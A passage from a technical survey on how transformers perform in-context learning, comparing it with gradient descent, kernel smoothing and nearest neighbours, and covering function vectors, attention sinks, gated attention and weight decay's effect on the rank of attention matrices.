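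Kernel smoothing is a natural candidate for how transformers learn nonlinear functions from examples in the prompt. Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, tested this on smooth functions on a sphere, using 50,000 training tasks. Their network had softmax attention in the last layer and ReLU attention before it. They compared the last layer's attention scores with a Gaussian kernel of fixed width. The average correlation fell from 0.86 with 4 examples in the prompt to 0.75 with 8, 0.69 with 16 and 0.67 with 32.

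The first figure is weak evidence because four points can easily line up by chance, and the average p-value was 0.14. The evidence is stronger with 32 examples, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the scores unexplained. Any kernel that falls with distance would also correlate with a Gaussian. The scores clearly favour nearby examples, but this is a weaker result than the near-exact agreement in the one-layer classifier.

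Another possibility is that early layers compute useful features and a later layer fits a linear model to them. For a cubic function of one number $x$, the features would be 1, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. Von Oswald and colleagues used MLPs to compute the features and found that trained networks resembled a gradient step on learned features. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows by construction that attention with ReLU in place of softmax can compute the features itself, before a linear-attention layer does the regression.

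Hsu and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on random polynomials of degree four, with up to 32,000 training prompts. The design from their theory and an all-softmax transformer had similar errors. An all-linear transformer matched them at first but improved less as prompts grew longer or more numerous. They didn't report looking for polynomial features inside the trained networks, so the softmax transformer may reach the same accuracy in some other way.

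### Where linear attention falls behind

Some tasks depend on finding one token among many. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, analysed a version in which the output depends on a single token, the one with the largest dot product with a hidden direction. The head has to learn this direction and a second one that turns the chosen token into an output. For sequences of $L$ tokens, they calculate the lowest error of linear attention, among the weights they expect training to reach, as

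$$1-\frac{1+m_L^2}{L}$$

where $m_L$ is the average largest value among $L$ standard normal numbers. This works out at 0.34 for 2 tokens, 0.66 for 10 and 0.93 for 100, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Softmax attention can reach zero error at any length. When they fitted both kinds of head to finite datasets with three tokens per sequence, softmax had the lower error in every setting they tried.

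They also tested two functions between these extremes and found that softmax needs both its exponential and its normalisation in this task. A sigmoid-shaped function applied to each score separately did worse when sequence lengths varied, because the total weight was not constant. Softplus, which grows roughly in proportion to large scores, handled varying lengths once they divided each weight by the total. It still fell further behind softmax on longer sequences, because it grows too slowly for relevant tokens to outweigh many irrelevant ones.

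In another version of the task, the relevant token is only shifted along the hidden direction, so even a perfect observer can't always identify it. The best key vector then has a finite length, and the head spreads its attention across the plausible tokens. In the max-margin theorems, by contrast, attention weights grow without limit because the data always allow a clean separation.

Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, found a similar gap in linear regression itself. Standard experiments draw the inputs independently, whereas neighbouring items in real sequences tend to be related. In a solvable linear-attention model, they prove that a long prompt of $\ell$ correlated examples with an independent query is worth a shorter prompt of independent ones:

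$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1+\rho}{k_2+\rho}\,\ell$$

Here $\rho$ is the noise variance, and $k_2$ is the sum of an input's squared correlations with every input in the prompt, including itself, averaged over inputs. The experiments used 128 examples, inputs with 32 entries and a noise variance of 0.01. If the correlation between inputs is 0.61 for neighbours and fades exponentially with distance, those 128 examples are worth about 60 according to the formula. Trained linear and softmax networks both came close to this prediction.

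The agreement ends when the query is also correlated with the examples. Every network improved in this setting, but softmax networks improved much more than linear ones. Letey and colleagues suggest that softmax can put most of its weight on the examples most relevant to the query, while linear attention can only use sums over the whole prompt. Their theory does not cover softmax attention, and they didn't check this explanation against the trained weights.

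### What carries over to softmax, depth and nonlinear tasks

The experiments differ in how far they go beyond comparing answers.

| Source | Trained network | Closest known method | Evidence beyond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | One linear-attention layer | One gradient step | Weights compared and blended with the construction |
| Dragutinović and colleagues | One softmax head | Kernel smoother, or one kernel gradient step | Weights compared with the construction |
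| Gibson and colleagues | Two layers with MLPs | Four predictors, depending on data and training time | Connections disabled one at a time |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Up to 16 softmax layers | Least squares or the Bayesian prediction | Probes of internal vectors |
| Fu and colleagues | Deep softmax transformer | Newton's method | Predictions taken from each layer |
| Garg and colleagues | 12 softmax layers | Least squares, on linear tasks | Unfamiliar prompts |
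| Shen, Hsu and colleagues | ReLU layers, then one softmax layer | Gaussian smoother, loosely | Attention scores in the last layer |

Of the restatements, the claim that each layer performs one plain gradient step fits the results least well. It describes a single trained linear attention layer almost perfectly, but adding layers makes the network faster than gradient descent, and adding softmax turns the step into a kernel smoother with a trained width. Broadening "gradient descent" to include curvature corrections, kernels and variable step sizes can cover these cases, but each addition makes the claim harder to disprove.

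Kernel smoothing is a better description of softmax attention, which is mathematically identical to a kernel smoother. In the experiments, training often produces a kernel that favours examples similar to the query, but some heads attend to the most distant examples, and attention in memorising networks can be nearly uniform. In a deep network, the smoother works on vectors that earlier layers have already transformed, so a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs is only a rough approximation.

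The most general finding is that a large enough transformer, trained on enough different tasks, comes close to the best available prediction on prompts like those in training. This holds for softmax attention and deeper transformers, and to some extent for nonlinear functions. But it describes the goal of the computation, which more than one mechanism can achieve. Only Gibson and colleagues disabled parts of a trained network to find out which mechanism it used, and their transformer had two layers and a vocabulary of ten states.

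## In-context learning and gradient descent compared in pretrained language models

Results from transformers trained only on synthetic tasks may not carry over to language models, which learn from ordinary text. Dai, Sun and colleagues tested pretrained models directly in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022) and concluded that examples in a prompt act as "implicit finetuning", as if the model had briefly trained on them. Much of the later work responds to that claim.

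### The case for implicit fine-tuning

The derivation starts by dropping the softmax and the scaling. A head's output is then a sum over the tokens of the question plus a sum over the tokens of the examples. The regrouping that gives linear attention its memory matrix turns this into

$$o(q)\approx\Big(\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{question}}v_jk_j^\top+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{examples}}v_ik_i^\top\Big)\,q$$

Dai and colleagues treat the first sum as the head's starting weights and the second as an update to them. Gradient descent on a linear layer also changes the layer's weight matrix by a sum of outer products, each pairing an error signal with an input. They therefore match the values with the error signals and call the values "meta-gradients".

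The match is only formal. An error signal measures how wrong an output was, but a value is a token multiplied by $W_V$, and the derivation doesn't connect it to an error. The "starting weights" also change with every question, because they are computed from the question's tokens. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that standard attention may be more complex than their relaxed version, so their claim depends on the experiments.

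They tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. In one condition, the prompt contained up to 32 labelled examples. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same order, in a single pass, changing only the key and value matrices. The table gives percentages for the smaller model.

| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned | Examples in prompt | Share of fine-tuning's corrections that prompting also made |
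|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 66.7 |
| MR (film reviews, two labels) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 97.1 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| CB (whether a statement follows from a text) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 87.5 |

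The last column covers questions that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. Prompting also got 85.6 per cent of these right on average, and 89.4 per cent in the larger model. Accuracy alone could produce a high overlap, because a prompted model that answers 92.7 per cent of SST-2 questions correctly would get about that share of almost any set of them right. On SST-5 and CB the overlap exceeds what accuracy alone would give, though fine-tuning may have fixed the easiest questions. The measure also ignores questions that only prompting gets right, and on SST-2 prompting added 22 percentage points while fine-tuning added 3.

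Dai and colleagues also compared how prompting and fine-tuning changed each attention layer's output at the last token, relative to the run without examples. The cosine between the two changes averaged 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one, against about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also moved attention scores on the question's tokens closer to the prompted model's, raising the cosine from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model. The two methods gave somewhat similar rankings of the example tokens, with rank correlations of 0.193 and 0.214.

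As further support, they built a variant of attention modelled on momentum, which speeds up gradient descent by averaging recent steps. The variant adds a decaying sum of earlier values to the head's output. In models of 350 million parameters, it raised average accuracy with examples in the prompt from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. But the added sum also gives recent tokens more weight, which they say helps language modelling, so the gain can be explained without treating attention as gradient descent.

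### Untrained models and the direction of information flow

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the comparison of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output to length one before subtracting. Suppose a layer outputs $z$ without examples, $z+r$ with them and $z+r'$ after fine-tuning, where $r$ and $r'$ are random and unrelated. Random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles, so the cosine between the two changes should be about zero. If $r$ and $r'$ are each $\sqrt3$ times as long as $z$, however, both new outputs are twice as long as $z$, and the changes after rescaling are

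$$\frac{r-z}{2\|z\|}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r'-z}{2\|z\|}$$

Both now contain $-z$, and their cosine is 1/4. Pure noise of this size would have scored higher than the averages that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, leaving out the rescaling lowered the average from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the same comparison on a model with random weights, which can't learn from examples in its prompt, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learned algorithm. On the five datasets in this test, the cosine for attention outputs averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and untrained models. For changes in attention scores, the trained model averaged 0.22 and the untrained one 0.15. They conclude that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, which is too strong for the second measure.

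Deutch and colleagues' deeper objection is about the order in which a network computes. In a forward pass, the output of layer 5 depends only on the layers below it, a restriction they call "layer causality". Prompting obeys this restriction, but fine-tuning breaks it because the gradient that updates layer 5 starts from the error at the top of the network and passes down through every layer above layer 5. To reproduce that update, a prompt would have to change layer 5 using information that the network has not yet computed.

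Deutch and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent that follows the order of the layers. At each layer, they apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix to get a provisional prediction of the next token, then use the loss of that prediction to update that layer alone. The average cosine similarity with prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. A cosine of 0.167 still means an angle of about 80 degrees. The updates were also much larger than in ordinary fine-tuning, and the researchers could not rule out that their size, rather than the layer order, caused the improvement.

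None of this applies to the hand-built layer of von Oswald and colleagues, in which gradient descent fits only a small linear model. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the transformer itself, with all its layers. Deutch and colleagues object that the literature uses the same name for both ideas, and they criticize only the second.

### LLaMa-7B: order, outputs and weights

Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on LLaMa-7B, a 2023 language model. They object to equating the two because prompting is sensitive to the order of the examples. Deutch and colleagues point out that this objection does not apply to the fine-tuning of Dai and colleagues, who trained on the examples in sequence. But Shen and colleagues also measured the effect of order by putting eight AGNews examples in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied considerably more with prompting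 than with fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which can also depend on order.

They then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting with the ten most probable after fine-tuning on the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, where earlier work suggested a small internal model might be. In every case, the two lists overlapped clearly less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

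This is good evidence that in-context learning differs from the particular fine-tuning runs Shen and colleagues tried, which lasted 200 passes over at most eight examples. It is weaker evidence that in-context learning differs from gradient descent in general, because models fine-tuned with different learning rates and training lengths mostly overlapped little with each other either. Overfitting explains part of the gap. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 examples instead of eight, accuracy rose from 42 to 69 per cent on AGNews and from 49 to 75 per cent on SST-2. A model that needs 512 examples to learn a task by gradient descent, but only a few in its prompt, is probably drawing on something it already knows.

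Training length and prior exposure complicate all such comparisons. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data and may have used texts that the models had seen in pretraining. It instead uses formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow artificial rules, and trains each model until its performance peaks. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) looks for ways to make gradient descent act more like prompting, which would have little point if the two were already equivalent.

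Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built weights look nothing like real ones. In a model with LLaMa's vector size, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in von Oswald's key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75 per cent of those in the value matrix. LLaMa's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weaker than it looks, because rotating all the token vectors and adjusting the matrices to match would replace the zeros with other numbers without changing what linear attention computes. A trained model could therefore run the same algorithm with dense matrices.

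They also observed that GPT-J's ability to classify AGNews from examples stayed roughly constant over a stretch of pretraining while its weights kept changing. They conclude that many settings of the weights must support in-context learning, so a proof about one setting is not enough.

### Kernel regression and nearest neighbours

In the kernel smoothing account, the model instead answers by averaging the labels of similar examples. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, prove that ideal Bayesian inference from a prompt approaches such an average as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the pretraining text comes from hidden Markov models, in which unseen states generate the words.

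The experiment tested each of GPT-J's 448 heads separately. For each example, it recorded the largest attention weight that the last token gave to any token in that example, then used these weights to average the labels. The label with the highest total weight was the head's prediction. The best head for each task agreed with the model on 86.4 per cent of SST-2 questions, 83.6 per cent of Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and 73 to 77 per cent of questions in three tasks with tweets.

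These figures are less impressive than they seem. With two equally common labels, a head would agree with GPT-J on half the questions by chance, and picking the best of 448 heads inflates the result. On the tweet tasks, GPT-J was right only 52 to 54 per cent of the time, so there was little learning to explain. The figures for MNLI, a three-label inference task, are inconsistent. Han and colleagues report that the best head agreed with GPT-J on 62.8 per cent of questions, that the head was right on 97.4 per cent, and that GPT-J was right on 38.3 per cent. If all three figures refer to the same questions, the head and GPT-J could agree on at most 41 per cent.

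Han and colleagues note that their account can't explain why language models are sensitive to the order of the examples, or why the models often do well when the labels are random. A kernel average ignores order and should follow the labels even when they are random.

Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, compared nearest neighbours and gradient descent. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six classification datasets. For each question, they retrieved up to 30 similar examples, put them in the prompt, and gave the same examples to two simple classifiers, logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours. The second takes a vote among the examples closest to the question. Because the prompt held only the closest examples, the result of this vote was the most common label in the prompt.

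Narnoli and Surdeanu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With ten examples from AG News, GPT-4o-mini had a kappa of 0.87 with nearest neighbours and 0.84 with logistic regression. They conclude that in-context learning is slightly closer to nearest neighbours, but these values come from 50 questions, and the difference is a single answer. For Llama with 20 examples, the order reverses, with average kappas of 0.56 for nearest neighbours and 0.61 for logistic regression. The regression also used word frequencies, a crude representation of text, so the comparison is weak evidence about gradient descent on better features.

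The differences between datasets were much larger. On AuTexTification, where the task is to tell human from machine writing, GPT-4o-mini and nearest neighbours were both right about 58 per cent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.09, meaning they gave the same answer only slightly more often than chance would produce. On SST-2 with ten examples, GPT-4o-mini scored 92 per cent and nearest neighbours 72. Narnoli and Surdeanu found that the models agreed more with the classifiers on datasets where people judged the retrieved examples relevant (a correlation of 0.80 with 20 examples, though across just six datasets). When the examples were poor, the models seemed to rely on what they had learned in pretraining, which a classifier that sees only the prompt cannot do.

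### Examples with scores and the policy-gradient analogy

Some prompts contain earlier attempts at one task, each with a score, and ask for a better attempt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compare this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that samples outputs and changes the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. They build a linear-attention layer by hand in which the score sets the attention weight:

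$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)\,y_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector at the final position, $y_i$ represents attempt $i$, $r_i$ is its score and $\bar r$ is the average score. In a simplified model whose output matrix is the identity, this is exactly the REINFORCE update for $h$, though Kaneko and Baldwin claim only an analogy. For scores of 80, 60 and 40, the layer moves $h$ towards the first attempt and away from the third. A softmax head built the same way has only positive weights, so it moves $h$ towards all three by different amounts.

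Their experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families. On DROP (reading comprehension) and GSM8K (school mathematics), they put eight scored attempts in the prompt and measured how much the probability of each attempt changed. The rank correlation between scores and changes ranged from 0.49 to 0.74, and was near zero when they shuffled the scores. On DROP, the correlation averaged 0.63 with decimal scores and 0.06 with no scores in the prompt, so the models use the scores.

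They also took one REINFORCE step on the same eight attempts. In every model and task, the resulting changes in log-probability had a cosine similarity above 0.45 with those from prompting. That is a moderate resemblance, and any method that favours high-scoring attempts would show some of it. As the context grew, the change per attempt shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, as the formula implies, but this doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because softmax attention also divides a fixed total among the attempts.

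Scaling the output of certain attention heads gave more specific evidence. In each model, some heads had query–key products that closely followed the scores. Multiplying the output of these heads by 1.5 strengthened the correlation between scores and probability changes by 15 to 23 per cent, and halving it weakened the correlation by 31 to 42 per cent. Scaling randomly chosen heads in the same way changed the correlation by less than 5 per cent. The heads that followed the scores therefore help the models use them, though a model could use scores without following a policy gradient.

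### Function vectors

Other researchers studied the model's activations, the vectors it computes as it runs, without first choosing an algorithm to compare. In 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues found that a single vector can carry the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, and they called such vectors task vectors. Eric Todd and colleagues found the same that year and called theirs function vectors.

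Researchers get a function vector for naming capitals by running the model on prompts with pairs such as "France → Paris" and adding up the outputs of a few selected heads at the last token. They then give the model "Norway →" with no examples and add the vector to its activations at that position, usually in a middle layer. If the method works, the model answers "Oslo". They usually select the heads by copying the output of one head at a time from one run into another and measuring the effect on the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) offers a selection method based on how far a head's output on a task departs from its average behaviour. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the vectors stay effective when the wording of the prompt varies.

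In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the examples combine into one vector, mainly in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each example, they blocked the last token from attending to the others, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the vector from all the examples. Adding the weighted sum to a prompt without examples restored most of the accuracy that adding the full vector did.

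Some of this additivity follows from the definition of attention, since a head's output is always a weighted sum of values. But Wang and colleagues also found that one fixed set of weights, shared by all the selected heads, works across many prompts, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

They then asked which examples matter most. When the task was to put verbs into the past tense, "put → put" was ambiguous because it could also mean copying the word, while "walk → walked" was unambiguous. In prompts with ten examples, three of them unambiguous, those three received 61 per cent of the attention that the selected heads gave to examples. The share fell to 32 per cent when the researchers stopped the examples from attending to one another, so the models use earlier examples to identify which later ones are informative.

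This preference comes largely from the keys. When Wang and colleagues replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts, the preference disappeared. They also found that, on most ambiguous tasks, replacing the final question mainly changed the total attention to the examples, while replacing all the examples changed which ones the heads favoured. The exception was capitalisation tasks, where the question mattered more.

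### Predicting the effect of an intervention

These accounts can all describe a prompted model after the fact, but they imply different results when researchers intervene on it. Suppose a researcher removes the examples and tries to restore the model's answers another way. If prompting is implicit fine-tuning, a suitable gradient step on those examples should restore the answers, but the steps that Shen and colleagues tried gave different outputs. Adding a function vector often does restore them. The reverse test is consistent with this, since in-context learning collapses when researchers erase the outputs of the selected heads.

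The accounts also differ in what they predict when the question changes. The one-step gradient formula and a kernel smoother on the inputs both give more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the question. For the question "cut", both would tend to favour "put → put" over "walk → walked". Wang and colleagues found instead that the heads favour examples that reveal the task, mostly regardless of the question. Softmax attention in these heads is still exactly equivalent to kernel smoothing, but the kernel does not measure how similar the inputs are, as the kernel account further assumes.

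Interventions can test whether a mixture of task vectors produces a predicted output, and also whether a single vector switches a task on. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) replaced the part of a transformer's activations that represents the task with a randomly chosen mixture of task vectors, and compared the output with a prediction calculated in advance. The KL divergence between the two, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.11 to 0.03 in one experiment and from 0.23 to 0.06 in another. When the vectors were assigned to the wrong tasks, it was 0.14 to 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the correct assignment.

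Function vectors have an advantage in such tests because researchers choose the heads for their effect on the answer. Wang and colleagues also report accuracy at the best layer and strength they found. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) points out that a successful injection doesn't by itself show whether the vector is a fixed direction for a task or a signal that depends on the input.

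The tasks also limit the conclusion. A language model can name capitals and change tenses before it sees any examples, so a vector only has to indicate which task to perform, whereas in linear regression the model has to get the function itself from the examples. Wang and colleagues give a simple theoretical model in which softmax attention and an MLP choose from a discrete set of tasks. It reproduces both the additivity and the preference for informative examples. They did not test whether longer or compositional reasoning works the same way.

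## Attention weights measured in pretrained language models

The kernel and support-vector accounts also have consequences for attention weights, which researchers can measure directly in any open-weight model. A kernel smoother must return an average of its values even when nothing in the text is relevant. If training behaves as the max-margin theorems describe, query–key matrices should have low rank and heads should put nearly all their weight on one token.

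### Attention sinks

Suppose the head in the worked example, with values 10, 20 and 30, has nothing useful to add to the current token. Its best output would be 0, because the residual connection adds the output to the token's vector. But the weights are positive and sum to one, so the weighted average of 10, 20 and 30 can't fall below 10. The head can get close to 0 only by attending to another token whose value is near 0. If a token with value 0 and score 6 is added to the original three, it receives 99 per cent of the attention, and the output falls from 14.25 to 0.14.

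Language models learn to use the first token of the text in this way. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" for early tokens that receive heavy weight regardless of their meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 per cent of its attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 per cent of heads met this test on ordinary text and 91 per cent on random tokens. The first token's value vector was much shorter than the others, so this attention added little to the output.

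The first token's key was short too. In the Gaussian form of softmax attention, a short key has a small length factor, which by itself would make the token less of a sink. Gu and colleagues found that the angle compensates for this, because the first key points in nearly the same direction as the queries and its dot products with them are much larger than those of other keys. A key that is shorter and has a larger dot product must also be closer to the query. In kernel smoothing terms, the first token is a data point with a near-zero value that lies close to almost every query.

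A stricter threshold gives lower figures. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted a head as having a sink only if the first token received at least 80 per cent of its attention. They found sinks in 46 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. They argue that sinks protect a deep model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the tokens' vectors too similar. When they removed the marker that opens the text from a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word spread much further through the other tokens' vectors.

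That test is hard to interpret, because removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always in first place, removing it eliminated the sinks but also raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Their comparison of models trained on different text lengths avoids this problem. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts formed many, and the losses were similar. Over-mixing predicts this, but longer texts also contain more irrelevant tokens for a head to ignore.

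Both explanations depend on the residual connection as well as the softmax. *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise* (2026) makes this explicit by proving a bound. Suppose the first token's value has length at most 0.01 and the attention-weighted average of the other values has length at least 1. The head must then put at least 94 per cent of its attention on the first token to change the current token's vector by less than 0.05.

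### Removing the sum-to-one rule

If sinks come from the rule that weights must be positive and sum to one, they should disappear when the rule is removed and remain when only the kernel changes. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models of about 60 million parameters with different kinds of attention. Where the weights did not sum to one, the researchers rescaled them afterwards to apply the same 30 per cent threshold.

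| Weight on each token | Divided by the sum? | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the score (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of the score | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid of the score | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Linear attention with the $\phi$ of Katharopoulos and colleagues | Yes | 53.7% | 4.19 |
| Plain dot product | No | 0.0% | 3.99 |

Two other positive kernels produced even more attention sinks than the exponential, so the exponential is not the cause. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax with a sigmoid whose outputs are not divided by their sum cut the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 per cent, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

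A second experiment kept the softmax and gave each head an extra trainable key with a value fixed at zero. The sinks moved from the first token to this key, which acted as a sink in 73 per cent of heads. Gu and colleagues then replaced the zero value with longer and longer fixed vectors. With the longest vector of one type, only 1.5 per cent of heads still used the extra key as a sink, and 26 per cent used the first token again. Heads evidently need a position that can receive attention with little effect.

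*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for some tasks. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. A head can't output zero by keeping the ordinary tokens' values near zero, because it needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. A single softmax layer with a small enough error must therefore put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. Attention with ReLU, which doesn't force the weights to sum to one, solves the task with no attention on the first token.

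Ran-Milo notes that the proof requires only that the total weight never falls below some positive constant and that adding a token never raises the weight on another. Any kernel smoother with a positive kernel has both properties, so the kernel need not be exponential. For deeper networks, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

### Adding a gate

A head can also get the ability to output nothing while keeping its softmax. In 2023 Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss instead adds $e^b$, where $b$ is a trained number for each head. With $Z$ as the usual sum of exponentiated scores, this multiplies the head's output by

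$$\frac{Z}{Z+e^b}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this factor is a sigmoid gate, which opens when $\log Z$ exceeds $b$. In the worked example, $Z$ is 4.086, so with $b=0$ the output falls from 14.25 to 11.45. If every score were 4 lower, ordinary softmax would still return 14.25, because adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change its weights, but the modified head would return about 0.99. A small output can therefore indicate that nothing in the text matches the query, which softmax alone cannot express.

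Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, put the gate after the softmax. They multiply each entry of the head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector. In a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any one token, average attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and in one layer it fell from 83 to 4 per cent. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, which means the model predicted text better.

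Weaker gates removed much less of the sink. Attention on the first token was still 30 per cent when all heads shared the same gate values or when the gate was applied to the value vectors before averaging. It was 36 per cent when the trained gate values did not depend on the input, and 45 per cent when they could not fall below 0.5. To replace a sink, a gate must be able to shut off one head's output almost completely for some queries and not others. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that production models such as Qwen3-Next now use this design.

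Gates can have a smaller effect. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a gate lowered first-token attention only from 31.6 to 26.1 per cent, in models about ten thousand times smaller. Gates can also help in ways other than letting a head output almost nothing. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained models with the gpt-oss term, which already allows this, and then added a gate computed from each value vector, which can suppress irrelevant content in that value. At 10 million parameters, the gpt-oss term lowered the loss by 0.0185 and the gate lowered it by a further 0.0036. At 350 million, the reductions were 0.0103 and 0.0089, though the first has a standard error of 0.0084.

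The kernel account predicts the constraint behind these results and how it carries over to other positive kernels. It doesn't predict that most heads will usually have nothing to add, or which token will become the sink, because those depend on training. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared only after one or two thousand training steps and vanished with too little training data. When they replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token.

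### Weight decay and the rank of query–key matrices

A head's query–key matrix $W_K^\top W_Q$ has low rank by design. In the 2017 transformer it is 512 × 512, but its rank can't exceed 64, the number of entries in a key. The max-margin theorems suggest that training should lower the rank further, because training $W_K$ and $W_Q$ as separate matrices favours a product with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Weight decay, which most language-model training uses, also favours a small nuclear norm.

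In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) study a penalty on the squared entries of $W_K$ and $W_Q$. This penalty is never smaller than the corresponding penalty on the nuclear norm of the two matrices' product. They prove that the two penalties are equal at every stationary point of the penalized loss, and that their difference shrinks exponentially under gradient flow as long as the weights stay bounded. The proof holds for any differentiable loss, so it requires neither a softmax nor separable data.

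The effect is easiest to see in a linear network trained to reproduce a matrix with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the network is a product of two matrices and the penalty strength is 0.4, training subtracts 0.4 from each singular value and sets any that would become negative to zero. This leaves 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, so the rank drops from five to three. If the network is a single matrix, the same penalty divides every singular value by 1.4 and the rank stays at five.

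Low rank in a trained model could therefore come from either source. In the max-margin theorems, the weights grow without limit on data the model can separate, while weight decay keeps them finite. The two explanations agree only on separable data as the decay approaches zero, and a language model's loss on ordinary text doesn't approach zero. Varying only the weight decay helps to distinguish them.

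Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters with different strengths of weight decay in the attention layers. They measured pseudo-rank, the fraction of the singular values, taken from the largest down, needed to reach 95 per cent of their sum. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of the product of the query and key matrices, and the common setting of 0.1 had a noticeable effect compared with no decay. The product of the value and output matrices also lost rank, which the max-margin theorems don't cover because they hold those weights fixed. In Llama 2 7B, corresponding rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ had nearly equal lengths, as the theory predicts for a model trained with weight decay.

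In *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) prove that weight decay lowers a related measure of rank in a class of deep networks, regardless of how well the networks perform. In their experiments, the measure fell with stronger decay even in networks that misclassified many training examples. A margin argument can't explain this, because it requires every example to be classified correctly. Their theorems don't cover standard transformers, which have softmax and residual connections.

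Results from a larger language model support the low-rank prediction less well. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, with several values of weight decay. With the default of 0.1, the query–key matrices were nearly full rank for their size, as were those in the fully trained public model. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved their rank but left the value–output product close to full rank. Among the values tried, 1.0 also produced the models that learned reasoning tasks best in later fine-tuning.

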